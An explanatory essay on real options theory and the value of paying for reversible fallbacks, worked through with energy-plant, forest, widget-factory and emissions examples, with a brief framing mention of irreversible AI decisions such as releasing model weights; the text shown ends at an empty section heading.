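# Paying for a Reversible Fallback: Option Value in Energy Transitions and AI Development

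## What are a reversible fallback, a lock-in-prone path and a real option?

A power company is choosing between two new plants. One burns only natural gas and, on today's fuel forecasts, will make electricity more cheaply than anything else the company could build. The other also burns gas but costs slightly more, because its design lets the company switch it to another fuel later. If the company buys the second plant and gas stays cheap, it will have spent the extra money for nothing. If gas becomes expensive or a government restricts it, the company can convert the second plant, whereas with the first it would have to keep paying for gas, rebuild or close.

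Economists study such choices in real options theory. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a later step such as investing, switching, expanding or abandoning. Taking that step is called exercising the option. The gas-only plant is a lock-in-prone path because it looks best on current estimates but becomes costly or impossible to leave. The second fuel is a fallback, which the company keeps available in case the main path disappoints. The premium is the extra amount the company pays now to have the fallback, and the switching cost is the further amount it will pay if it converts. Governments face the same problem when they decide which energy system to build around. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence face it when a step is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's learned parameters for anyone to copy.

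### What a now-or-never calculation leaves out

Companies usually compare projects by net present value (NPV), which is expected benefits minus expected costs, with later amounts discounted to today. The textbook rule is to invest if the NPV is positive and to choose the rival project with the higher NPV. Applied to the two plants, this rule almost automatically favours the gas-only one. A planner who assumes that the plant will burn gas for its whole life assigns no value to the ability to burn a second fuel. Averaging over a hundred possible gas prices does not change this if the plant is assumed to burn gas at every price.

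Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the omission with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100, so building today has an NPV of $300, which satisfies the textbook rule. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gives up the first year's sale but avoids building if the price falls, and today's NPV is $386. The freedom to decide later is therefore worth the difference, $86.

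The arithmetic in the first sum is correct, and if the firm had to build now or never, it should build now. But a firm that can wait gives up a valuable choice by building now, and Pindyck counts that loss as part of the cost of the investment. If the factory cost less than $642, though, the year of income lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a low price, and the firm should build at once.

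One remedy is the "expanded" NPV that Trigeorgis describes in *Real Options*, which is the ordinary NPV plus the value of the options that active managers would have. He calls the ordinary NPV static because it is calculated as if managers follow a fixed plan whatever happens. The convertible plant's static NPV is lower by the premium, but its expanded NPV also includes what conversion would save, net of the switching cost, in futures where the company would want to convert.

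### When an option has value

Waiting has option value when three conditions hold together. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists them as uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more before deciding. Its example is a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming, knowing the value of the crops but not of the forest's ecology. In the chapter's made-up figures, preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if the ecology proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while keeping it for one period and then clearing it yields 140 either way. A government that waits can therefore preserve the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, a choice it loses if it clears the land at the start.

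The value disappears if any one of the conditions is missing. If the power company knew the future price of gas, it would know which plant to buy. If it could swap plants for free, it would buy today's cheapest and swap when another became cheaper. The learning condition is the easiest to forget. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) states that postponement gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime. For a fallback to have value, the news must also arrive while the fallback still works. The power company can't switch to a second fuel if the last supplier closed the year before gas became expensive.

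A company should pay something for an option even if it cares only about the average outcome and not about the spread of outcomes, so risk aversion is not required.

Lowell argues in *Applying Financial Option Theory to Utility Resource Planning*, a 1994 paper from the American utility New England Electric, that power companies meet the conditions more often than not. A plant's benefits depend on demand and fuel prices that nobody forecasts well, the company can usually speed up, delay or cancel the project, and it can't recover all the money it has spent.

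"Partly" matters because few decisions are wholly irreversible. A cleared forest, to use the OECD chapter's example, may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much like the old one but differs ecologically. It is more useful to ask how much a reversal would cost, how long it would take, and who would have to agree.

The financial side is sunk cost, which is spending the owner cannot recover if the decision is reversed. In Pindyck's example, the owner of a steel plant can sell it to another steelmaker, but if demand for steel has fallen, the buyer faces the same poor market and will pay less. Office equipment and trucks have buyers in many industries but still resell for well below their original price, so even general-purpose purchases are partly irreversible.

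Even when money is plentiful, a switch can be held up by the time it takes or the agreement it requires. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) reports that the American aviation regulator had spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion trying to replace air traffic control technology from the 1950s and 1960s, and was still relying on it. Sometimes agreement is the only obstacle. Pindyck notes that capital controls may stop a foreign investor from selling an asset that would otherwise find a buyer. The power company, by contrast, can convert its plant largely without anyone else's agreement, which is a good part of the fallback's appeal.

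### How a path becomes hard to leave

Sunk cost is the simplest cause of lock-in. Once the gas plant is built, its owner will run it as long as the electricity sells for more than the fuel and upkeep. A new rival plant also has to earn back its construction cost. So a technology that would be cheaper if neither plant had been built can lose to the one already in place, even if nobody has made a mistake.

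Increasing returns are a separate cause of lock-in, and they affect whole markets. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), begins with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers have no preference between left and right, but each side becomes more attractive as others choose it. Some accident puts one side ahead, and everyone ends up driving there. No driver can then change the outcome alone, and a small reward for driving on the other side would not persuade a sensible driver to switch.

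The model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, one naturally inclined to each. Buyers arrive in random order, and every purchase raises that technology's payoff for later buyers. Suppose B's natural buyers initially rate it 10 points above A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its rating. Once A leads by more than 10 adopters, even B's natural buyers choose A, so everyone does from then on and the lead keeps growing. Which technology wins depends on the order of arrival, and the winner may not be the one that would have served people better in the long run. Each further sale of A also increases the subsidy needed to make buyers choose B, so a subsidy that could have tipped the market early on is too small later.

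The light-water reactor is a well-known candidate for lock-in in energy. It dominates the market for power reactors, although engineers have considered other designs superior. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces this dominance largely to early adoption. The role of early adoption is easier to establish than the reactor's inferiority, because nobody has built the rival designs in comparable numbers and improved them for as long.

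Arthur's buyers take what is on offer. Unruh adds the organisations that grow up around a technology, and calls the hold of fossil fuels on industrial economies carbon lock-in. He describes four kinds of increasing returns: unit costs fall with volume, producers learn by doing, growing adoption makes buyers confident that the technology will last, and networks become more useful as they spread. Institutions reinforce these effects. In Unruh's account of American electricity, regulators approve new capacity, larger scale makes power cheaper and more reliable, households and inventors find new uses for it, demand rises, and regulators approve more capacity. Engineering schools also teach the established design, trade associations and unions lobby for it, and companies reinvest their profits in it. Between 1952 and 1995, nearly 90 percent of investment capital in the United States came from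 companies' own cash flow, which they tend to invest in what they already do.

Unruh offers a narrative, not a formal model, so the paper is better evidence for how lock-in arises than for how strong it is. Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Electric light displaced gas light, for example, and trucks took over from trains. But Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In* (2016), judge energy especially prone to lock-in because its infrastructure is expensive and lasts a long time.

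The cost of using a fallback can therefore rise even if its owner does nothing. As others adopt the main path, makers of the alternative go out of business, as Unruh describes for steam and electric cars in the early twentieth century. The skills and spare parts needed to use the alternative disappear with them.

### What an option is not

People often use "keeping options open" for several different precautions. The power company could take any of these against dear gas:

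- It could build the convertible plant, which is an option. It runs on gas for now and decides about the other fuel later, when it knows more.
- It could build one gas plant and one wind farm, which is diversification. It holds both from the start and pays for both, and some of its money will be in the worse technology whatever happens.
- It could buy a contract that pays out when the gas price passes some level, which is insurance. The money softens the blow, but the plant still burns gas.
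- It could look for the plant that does tolerably well under every gas price it can imagine, which is robustness. This is a standard for judging a plan, and people tend to reach for it when they cannot agree on the probabilities.

The categories overlap in practice. A convertible plant may well be the robust choice, and a wind farm also teaches its owner how to build the next one, which is a kind of option. Valuing them still requires different calculations. An option's value depends on what its holder will learn and do, whereas diversification and insurance can reduce risk for an owner who never makes another decision. Pindyck's widget factory example illustrates this with hedging, which is closely related to insurance. The firm can sell futures contracts that cancel out the price risk entirely. Building today is then worth $300 for certain instead of $300 on average, but waiting is still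 better.

Trigeorgis distinguishes an option to defer, such as a one-year lease on oil land that lets a company see where prices go before it drills, from an option to switch, such as a refinery that can run on fuel oil, gas or electricity. Someone who defers has no plant in the meantime and mainly loses income. Someone with an option to switch has a working plant from the first day but pays a premium for it, and may pay again to convert. A fallback is an option to switch. Trigeorgis correctly concludes that a firm should accept some positive premium for flexible technology over rigid technology, but that premium could be very small. *Option Valuation of Flexible Investments*, a study of a coal-fired plant under American sulphur limits, found that the ability to switch coals was worth little to the utility, but that the possibility of installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the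 exhaust, lowered its expected costs.

### Where the theory came from

Most of the early work was about deferral, starting with decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will in important cases justify restricting it somewhat. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher later admitted to having made this substitution, along with generations of other cost-benefit analysts.

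The financial branch developed separately. Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977, according to *Real Options Analysis*, for applying option pricing to investments other than securities. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) then worked out when to invest if a project's benefits and costs both change unpredictably over time. For reasonable parameter values, their simulations favoured waiting until the benefits were twice the costs. That is a threshold for starting an irreversible project, not the premium to pay for a convertible one. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck turned the approach into a general account of how firms invest.

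The two branches measure slightly different things. The environmental economists' quasi-option value is the value of what one will learn if one postpones the irreversible step. It can be positive even where going ahead at once is better, because it leaves out the income lost by waiting. Fisher showed in 1997 that the land model and Dixit and Pindyck's investment model are formally equivalent, while the OECD chapter, citing later work, treats the two values as distinct but related. The chapter has little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. In one study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but the effect mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

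New England Electric was using the method by 1994. A bidder had offered it the right to extend a 15-year contract for power from a gas-fired plant by five years, at a price above what the company expected to pay elsewhere. Valued the usual way, the extension would lose $2.3 million. Lowell valued it as an option at $7 million, because the company would extend the contract only if power had become expensive. His range was $2 million to $20 million, depending on how much the plant's net benefits might fluctuate. All of this value also depended on the seller still being in business 15 years later.

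## How large a premium is a fallback worth?

Suppose the power company is choosing among three plants, and gas will be either cheap or expensive over the plant's life. The costs below are invented lifetime totals in millions of dollars.

- Path L is the gas-only plant. It costs 100 if gas stays cheap and 160 if gas becomes expensive, and the company cannot leave it.
- Path A is a plant built for the second fuel from the start. It costs 120 in both futures.
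- Path F is the convertible plant, which starts on gas like Path L but carries a premium, m. If gas stays cheap, it costs 100 plus m. If gas becomes expensive, the company converts and pays Path A's 120, a switching cost of 10 and the premium, which comes to 130 plus m.

If the probability of expensive gas is p, the expected cost is 100 + 60p for Path L, 120 for Path A and 100 + m + 30p for Path F. The break-even premium is the value of m at which Path F has the same expected cost as the cheaper of the other two.

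When p is below 1/3, Path L is the cheaper alternative to the convertible plant. Converting saves the company 30 if gas becomes expensive (130 instead of 160), so it should pay a premium of up to 30p for the convertible plant. At p = 1/3, Paths L and A both cost 120 on average. Above that, Path A is the cheaper alternative, so the break-even premium for Path F is 20 − 30p, which reaches zero at p = 2/3. If p is higher still, the company should build for the second fuel at once, even if the manufacturer offers convertibility for free.

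| Chance of expensive gas | Path L | Path A | Path F before the premium | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 106 | 120 | 103 | 3 |
| 20% | 112 | 120 | 106 | 6 |
| 33.3% | 120 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 50% | 130 | 120 | 115 | 5 |
| 66.7% | 140 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 80% | 148 | 120 | 124 | 0 |

A fallback becomes more valuable as trouble becomes likelier, but only up to the probability at which the company would otherwise be indifferent between L and A. Beyond that, the company has an increasingly good reason to skip gas altogether. A price of 12 for the convertible design is too high at any probability. If the manufacturer charges 5, Path F is the cheapest choice for any p between 1/6 and 1/2, so the company needn't know p exactly.

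Path L's average cost isn't enough to work out the premium, because a rare, severe risk justifies a larger premium than a common, mild one with the same average cost. In the table, expensive gas has a 20 percent chance, Path L costs 112 on average, and the break-even premium is 6. If expensive gas had only a 10 percent chance but pushed Path L's cost to 220, the average would still be 112, but the break-even premium would be 9. If it had a 40 percent chance and pushed the cost to 130, the average would again be 112, but the fallback would be worth nothing because converting also costs 130.

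### Late news, false alarms and costly conversion

The calculation so far assumes that the company always learns the future of gas in time to convert. Suppose instead that it learns in time only with probability q, whichever way the price goes, and otherwise stays on gas. At p = 0.2 the break-even premium becomes 30pq, which is 3 if q is 0.5. The range of p that favours the fallback also shrinks. With q at 0.5, the break-even premium peaks at 5 and reaches zero at p = 4/9.

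News can be wrong as well as late. If p is again 0.2 and the company's forecast is right 80 percent of the time in either future, it will predict expensive gas 32 percent of the time, and half of those predictions will be false alarms. Converting after a correct prediction saves 30, but converting after a false alarm wastes 30, because the company spends 130 when it could have spent 100. The gains and losses cancel, so the fallback is worth no premium. If the forecast is right 90 percent of the time, the fallback is worth a premium of 3, half of what it would be worth with perfect news.

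This is because the company should convert only if it comes to believe that gas is more likely than not to be expensive, so weaker news won't change its decision.

The less a company already knows, the faster new evidence changes its beliefs. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, represents an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, where the share of black marbles is the estimated chance of an unfavourable outcome. Each new observation adds a marble. Investors with one black marble out of five and with 100 out of 500 both estimate the chance at 20 percent, but the first needs four bad observations in a row to think bad outcomes more likely than not, while the second needs 301. A fallback suits the first investor much better, provided the observations come soon enough to act on.

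An increase in the switching cost hurts the company less than an equal increase in the premium, because the company pays the switching cost only if it converts. At p = 0.2, each extra million of switching cost lowers the break-even premium by 0.2 million, so raising the switching cost from 10 million to 25 million cuts the break-even premium from 6 million to 3 million. At 40 million, converting costs as much as staying on expensive gas, and the fallback is worthless. The same ratio applies to building more into the plant now to make conversion cheaper. At p = 0.2, each extra million spent today has to cut the switching cost by at least five million.

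Discounting usually lowers the break-even premium too. Suppose the extra cost of expensive gas (60 on Path L, or 30 for a company that converts) falls due in ten years. At a 5 percent discount rate, a dollar due then is worth 61 cents today, so the break-even premium at p = 0.2 drops from 6 to 3.7. If the cost falls due in 20 years, the premium drops to 2.3.

Compared with Path A, though, the convertible plant benefits from discounting, because its owner pays for conversion ten years from now, while a company that builds Path A pays its extra 20 today. Even if expensive gas were certain, Path F would cost 118.4 plus the premium, so the company should pay a premium of up to 1.6. That 1.6 comes entirely from paying for conversion later, not from learning.

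When Path L is the best alternative, these reductions multiply. At p = 0.2, with a 50% chance that the news arrives in time, a switching cost of 25 and a ten-year delay, the break-even premium is 0.2 × 0.5 × 15 × 0.61, or about 0.9. If we ignore the timing of the news and the switching cost, the same plant is worth a premium of 6.

### What waiting is worth

A company that doesn't need the electricity yet can also stay flexible by building nothing until it knows more. Suppose a project costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chance. The investor will find out which before a second chance to build. To keep the sums simple, there is no discounting, and the investor loses no income by waiting. The investor could follow any of these plans:

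- Never build, which is worth 0.
- Build now, which is worth 10 on average (110 minus 100).
- Settle today on building later, whatever the news, which is also worth 10.
- Wait for the news and build only if the project is worth 160, which yields 60 half the time and is therefore worth 30.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines option values as differences in value between such plans. The project's NPV is the gain from building now rather than never, which is 10. The simple option value (SOV) is the gain from being able to build later without learning anything, compared with never building. Here that is also 10. The quasi-option value (QOV) is the further gain from learning before the later decision, which is 30 minus 10, or 20.

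The Dixit-Pindyck value is the gain from being able to wait at all. It equals the value of the best plan for an investor who can wait and learn (30) minus the value of the best now-or-never plan (10), so it is also 20.

Traeger's rule is to invest now only if the NPV exceeds the QOV plus the SOV. Here the NPV is 10 and the sum is 30, so the investor should wait. The SOV belongs in the rule because the NPV compares building now with never building, and an investor who waits can still build later.

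Leaving out the SOV can lead to the wrong decision. In Pindyck's widget factory example, building today has an NPV of $300, while waiting to see next year's price is worth $386. A firm that waited a year but learned nothing would still build, and the value of that plan today, $273, is the SOV. The QOV is the remaining $114 (all figures are rounded to the nearest dollar). A manager who compared only the QOV with the $300 would build at once, which is a mistake because the SOV and QOV together make waiting worth $386.

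The Dixit-Pindyck value gives a shorter rule, which is to wait if the value is positive and, if it is zero, to build if the ordinary NPV is positive.

### Do the two option values coincide?

For the project worth 160 or 60, the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are both 20. For the widget factory, they are $114 and $86 respectively. Economists argued for several years about which case is typical.

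Fisher had argued for equivalence on the grounds that learning and the freedom to postpone are worth nothing without each other. He hoped the equivalence would let environmental economists use the much larger body of results on financial options. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the QOV and the value of postponement irrespective of uncertainty, which can be negative. In the widget factory example, a firm that expects to learn nothing loses $27 by building next year instead of today. Subtracting this loss from the $114 gives the $86.

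Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, showed that part of Fisher's claim holds. They read the proof as assuming that an investor who expects no news will wait anyway. The two values are equal if that assumption holds and waiting is worth no more than never building. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 2 or nothing, with equal probability. Its NPV is zero, and postponing it without learning gains nothing either. Both option values then equal half the discount factor (today's value of one unit received in the second period).

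If the good return is 4 instead of 2, the Dixit-Pindyck value and the QOV differ. The NPV of building now is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the SOV is 0.9 and the QOV is 0.45. Their sum is 1.35, which exceeds the NPV, so the investor should wait, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 0.35. With a discount factor of 0.6, the sum is only 0.9, so the investor should build now. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then zero, although the QOV is 0.3.

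Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). The paper expresses both values in terms of traded options and finds that they match when the decision is easy or when waiting costs nothing, as in the project worth 160 or 60. It concludes that quasi-option value is of little practical use, because it misleads on its own and adds nothing once corrected. Traeger sees more use in it, arguing that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more straightforward guide to whether to wait, but that the QOV and SOV show the gain from learning and the cost of delay separately.

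The break-even premium is the Dixit-Pindyck kind of value, because it compares the best plan with the fallback to the best plan without it. In the three-plant example with p at 0.5, an owner of the convertible plant who learns nothing faces an expected cost of 130 before the premium, whether or not the owner converts. With timely news, the cost falls to 115. Learning is therefore worth 15 to that owner, but the break-even premium is only 5, because the company could have built Path A for 120. A company that mistook the value of learning for the value of the fallback could pay up to three times what the fallback is worth.

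### When prices never settle

Real fuel prices don't move once and then stay put. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the investor can build at any time, and the project's value follows a geometric Brownian motion. This is a random walk in percentage terms, so the investor always knows what the project is worth today but never what it will be worth tomorrow. Pindyck's version of their solution gives the value at which to invest:

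V* = I × b/(b − 1)

Here I is the sunk cost and V* is the threshold, the lowest project value at which the investor should go ahead. The number b is greater than 1 and comes from

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

where r is the risk-free interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the project's yearly percentage changes in value. The payout rate, δ, is the income that the finished project yields each year as a share of its value. An investor who waits goes without it.

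The threshold formula follows from two conditions. While the investor waits, the right to invest is worth k × V^b, where V is the project's current value and k is a constant. At the threshold V*, this must equal the project's value minus the investment cost, so k × V*^b = V* − I. The value of waiting and the value of investing must also rise at the same rate with V at that point, or the investor could do better by choosing a different threshold. Since the value of investing rises one for one with V, b × k × V*^(b − 1) = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives V*/b = V* − I, which rearranges to V* = I × b/(b − 1).

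With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, b is 2, so the investor should not build until the project is worth twice its cost. Even when the project is worth only its cost, so that its NPV is zero, the right to build it later is worth a quarter of that cost.

The factor of two depends heavily on the inputs. The project must be worth 1.4 times its cost if volatility is 10 percent, and 2.8 times if volatility is 30 percent. Pindyck calls 20 to 30 percent conservative for many projects. With volatility back at 20 percent, doubling the payout rate to 8 percent lowers the threshold to about 1.4, because the investor loses more income by waiting. As the payout rate grows without limit, the threshold falls toward 1, which is the ordinary NPV rule. If the payout rate stays the same, a higher interest rate raises the threshold, because it lowers the present value of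 a cost paid later.

A similar threshold should govern when to use a fallback, because converting a plant is itself an irreversible investment, equal to the switching cost. If the savings from conversion fluctuate in the same way, at the same rates, the company should keep burning gas until conversion would save twice what it costs. An owner who delays after conversion first becomes profitable may be right to wait, because the gas price could fall again and the company would have paid to convert for nothing. The 30 saved in the two-future example is therefore an overestimate for a market where prices never settle, since the company will burn expensive gas for some time before switching makes sense.

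The formula assumes that the opportunity never expires. If a rival may take the site or a lease is about to run out, the investor has less time to wait and the threshold is lower. The formula also requires an appropriate discount rate. Pindyck derives one from market prices where investors can trade assets whose prices move with the project's value, as they can for most commodities. Such assets may not exist for a new product unlike anything on the market. The investor can still do the calculation, but has to choose a discount rate with little guidance from theory.

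Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory recommends. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines invested in capacity, and how much. The option model fitted both the timing and the size of the investments, and statistical tests rejected the plain NPV rule. Copper mining is a favourable case because mine owners can check the metal's traded price every day.

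### Why only bad news matters for waiting

In the published version of *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) argued for the bad-news principle. Given a project's current return, the decision to invest now or wait depends only on how severe the possible bad news is, regardless of how good the good outcomes could be.

A rule of thumb in the 1980 version shows why. An investor should invest now only if waiting would cost more than the chance that next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the project worth 160 or 60, the chance is one half and the mistake is 40, so the investor should wait unless waiting costs more than 20. The good outcome of 160 does not affect this threshold.

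Changing the figures confirms it. If the good outcome is worth 400 instead of 160, building now is worth 130 and waiting is worth 150, so both rise by 120 and the gap is still 20. If instead the bad outcome drops from 60 to 40, building now is worth 0, waiting is still worth 30, and the gap widens to 30. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, explains why the good outcome cancels out. An investor who builds today and one who waits for good news will both own the project once the good news arrives, so they differ only in what happens until then.

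A high NPV is therefore a poor argument against waiting. A project that costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or 60 has an NPV of 430, but the investor should still wait if the delay costs less than 20. If the project is instead equally likely to be worth 112 or 101, its NPV is only 6.5, but it makes money either way, so the investor should build today if waiting costs anything.

Maoz also concludes that if a government caps profits only above the level at which firms would already have invested, the cap lowers the project's value but doesn't change when firms invest. A firm deciding whether to build an energy plant would ignore such a cap, provided it trusted the government not to lower it later.

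*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) expresses the same logic as a tax. Planners who ignore the chance to learn will still make the right choice if they pay a tax on irreversible development equal to the expected loss from futures in which they would want to undo it. In the example, the tax is 20.

Which cost changes affect the value of a fallback depends on what the company would build without it. At p = 0.2, the alternative is Path L, and the fallback is worth a premium because it limits the damage from expensive gas. If cheaper gas reduced the good-future costs of Paths L and F by 10 each, the break-even premium would still be 6. At p = 0.5, the alternative is Path A, and the convertible plant is a bet that gas will stay cheap. The same reduction in good-future costs then doubles the break-even premium from 5 to 10, while raising Path L's bad-future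 cost from 160 to 300 makes no difference because the company would not have built Path L anyway.

Bernanke's theory was meant to explain why investment collapses in some years and booms in others. In one of his examples, an economy that imports energy faces a new cartel of exporters, and nobody knows how long the cartel will last. Investors can turn their resources into machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they can't undo the choice. Investment may collapse under this uncertainty, even though machines look like a better holding than idle resources in every period. The model leaves out partly reversible investments, such as oil-fired plants that can be converted to coal, although Bernanke thought it could be extended to include them. Convertible machines would make mistakes less costly, so investors would have less reason to delay investing.

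### What risk aversion adds

Pindyck's threshold, like the break-even premium, doesn't depend on risk aversion. It rises with volatility even if the firm is indifferent to risk or its shareholders can diversify the risk away.

Fisher distinguishes both modern option values from an older concept, also called option value, that Cicchetti and Freeman introduced in 1971. The older value does depend on risk aversion, and economists now generally agree that it can be positive or negative.

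A company that dislikes uncertainty should pay more for a fallback that replaces a gamble on gas, and less for one that replaces a plant whose cost is already certain. The three plants illustrate both cases. Suppose the company adds a tenth of the gap between a plant's best and worst cost to its average cost, as a crude allowance for uncertainty. The gap is 60 for Path L, 30 for Path F and zero for Path A. At p = 0.2, the allowance raises Path L from 112 to 118 and Path F, before the premium, from 106 to 109, so the company will pay up to 9 for convertibility instead of 6. At p = 0.5, the alternative is Path A, which still costs 120, while Path F rises from 115 to 118, so the company will pay up to 2 instead of 5.

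## When does irreversibility argue against the fallback?

The three-plant example favours flexibility in two ways. The convertible plant is the only one the company can change later, and the company will learn about the price of gas whatever it builds. In other cases, the flexible-looking step also ties up money, or only those who commit get the new information. Keeping options open can then be a mistake, even for someone who expects to learn a great deal.

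### What Epstein proved

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asks how the prospect of better information should change what someone does today. The decision maker acts, receives a signal, acts again and then learns the truth. Epstein compares two such problems that differ only in the signal. One signal is more informative than the other if no decision maker would do worse with it than with the other.

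Suppose the first step is all or nothing, such as clearing a forest or leaving it alone, and clearing leaves nothing further to decide. The prospect of better information later then never turns a decision to preserve into a decision to clear. It doesn't change the value of clearing, because no choice remains, and it can raise but not lower the value of preserving.

Most first steps come in degrees, and for these the answer depends on the shape of the payoffs. Let x be the size of the first step and J(x, ξ) the best expected payoff still within reach, given x and the beliefs ξ that the decision maker holds after the signal. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J in x, which is what a little more x is worth at given beliefs:

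- If the slope is convex in beliefs, a better signal calls for an x at least as large.
- If it is concave, a better signal calls for an x no larger.
- If it is neither, there is no general answer. Losing some kinds of information would raise the best x, and losing others would lower it.

"Convex" here means that the slope's average at two different opinions is at least as high as its value at the opinion halfway between them. This matters because a better signal pushes opinions apart.

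In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. An extra acre of farmland is worth something later if the news favours farms, and nothing if it favours highways, because the planner will pave it anyway. Since that value never drops below zero, the slope is convex, and a planner who expects more informative news should pave less now, unless the news would not change the later decision.

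Saving is the counterexample. Suppose someone has $100 to spend over three periods. Money saved in the first period keeps its value until the second, but money carried from the second to the third will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter of its value, with equal odds. Spending is irreversible, so saving looks like the flexible choice, and one might expect people to save more in the first period if they will learn the return before choosing how much to carry into the third.

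In Epstein's model, whether the prospect of news raises or lowers saving depends on how much the saver dislikes uneven spending. If spending c in a period gives a utility of −1/c, the saver should put aside $71.1 when no news is coming and only $70.3 when the return will be known before the savings are divided between the last two periods. If the utility is 2√c, which makes lean periods easier to bear, the best amount rises from $71.9 to $73.8. With logarithmic utility, which lies between the two, the news makes no difference. Knowing the return lets the saver divide the money better, so any given amount saved provides more utility in the last two periods. A saver who strongly prefers even spending will use part of that gain to spend more today.

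Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider such exceptions rare. The saver's reversal happens only when the saver cares more about each period separately than about the total, whereas an NPV depends only on the total. In their simulations, the reversal came from unwillingness to shift spending between periods, not from risk aversion.

Narain and colleagues also reinterpret Epstein's example of a firm that orders machines before it knows what its product will sell for, and hires workers afterwards. Epstein found that better information about the price could raise or lower the order for machines. They argue that a small order is more flexible if workers can easily replace machines, and a large order is more flexible if they can't, so the firm moves towards flexibility in both cases. This saves the principle but makes it less useful,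 because the firm must first work out which order is more flexible.

Salanié and Treich later derived a necessary and sufficient condition in *Option Value and Flexibility*. They found that the effect of future information is generally ambiguous, although the classical models are among the exceptions. The power company can ignore the savings problem because the break-even premium compares total expected costs. A more serious difficulty arises when both available steps are hard to undo.

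### Sunk money and lasting gases

In climate policy, both acting and waiting are hard to reverse. A utility that installs scrubbers or replaces its coal plants can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than people feared. If it does nothing, the greenhouse gases it emits stay in the air for a very long time.

A fallback can also involve irreversible spending, which is easy to overlook. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes where nutrients from sewage feed algae. If an authority controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it waits too long to act, the trout may not come back even after the water clears, because another species has taken their place. Control is the flexible choice for the lake, but letting the pollution resume would not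 recover the money spent on a treatment plant.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the two effects as a tension between emitting less today, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be useless. Faster learning calls for lower emissions today if none of the control cost is sunk, but can call for either higher or lower emissions if some of it is.

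Even without sunk equipment, the prospect of learning can be a reason to do less now. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In an earlier version, they also adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of learning should make today's emissions cuts smaller. Neither analysis included sunk investment.

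An invented example shows how this can happen. Without cuts, a country will emit 5 units of gas this decade and 5 in the next, and the gas never leaves the air. Cutting *a* units in either decade costs *a*²/2. The final stock, *S*, causes damage of *sS*²/2, where the severity *s* is 0 or 2 with equal chance.

If the country will not learn the severity before the second decade, it should treat the severity as 1 and cut 3.3 units in each decade. If it will learn the severity by then, it should cut only 2.5 units now. It will then cut nothing more if the gas is harmless, and all 5 units of the second decade's emissions if it is harmful. The country can cut less now because it can cut more later if the gas proves harmful. The permanence of the gas does not make the country worse off, because it would never want to take gas back out of the air.

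Suppose the bad case is twice as severe. A country that cut 2.9 units now would want to cut 5.7 units later, but it would have only 5 units of emissions left. This limit raises the best cut today from 2.9 to 3.3 units. Permanence is now a reason to cut more today, but the best cut is still below the 4 units that would be right if the country expected to learn nothing new.

### Why the models disagree

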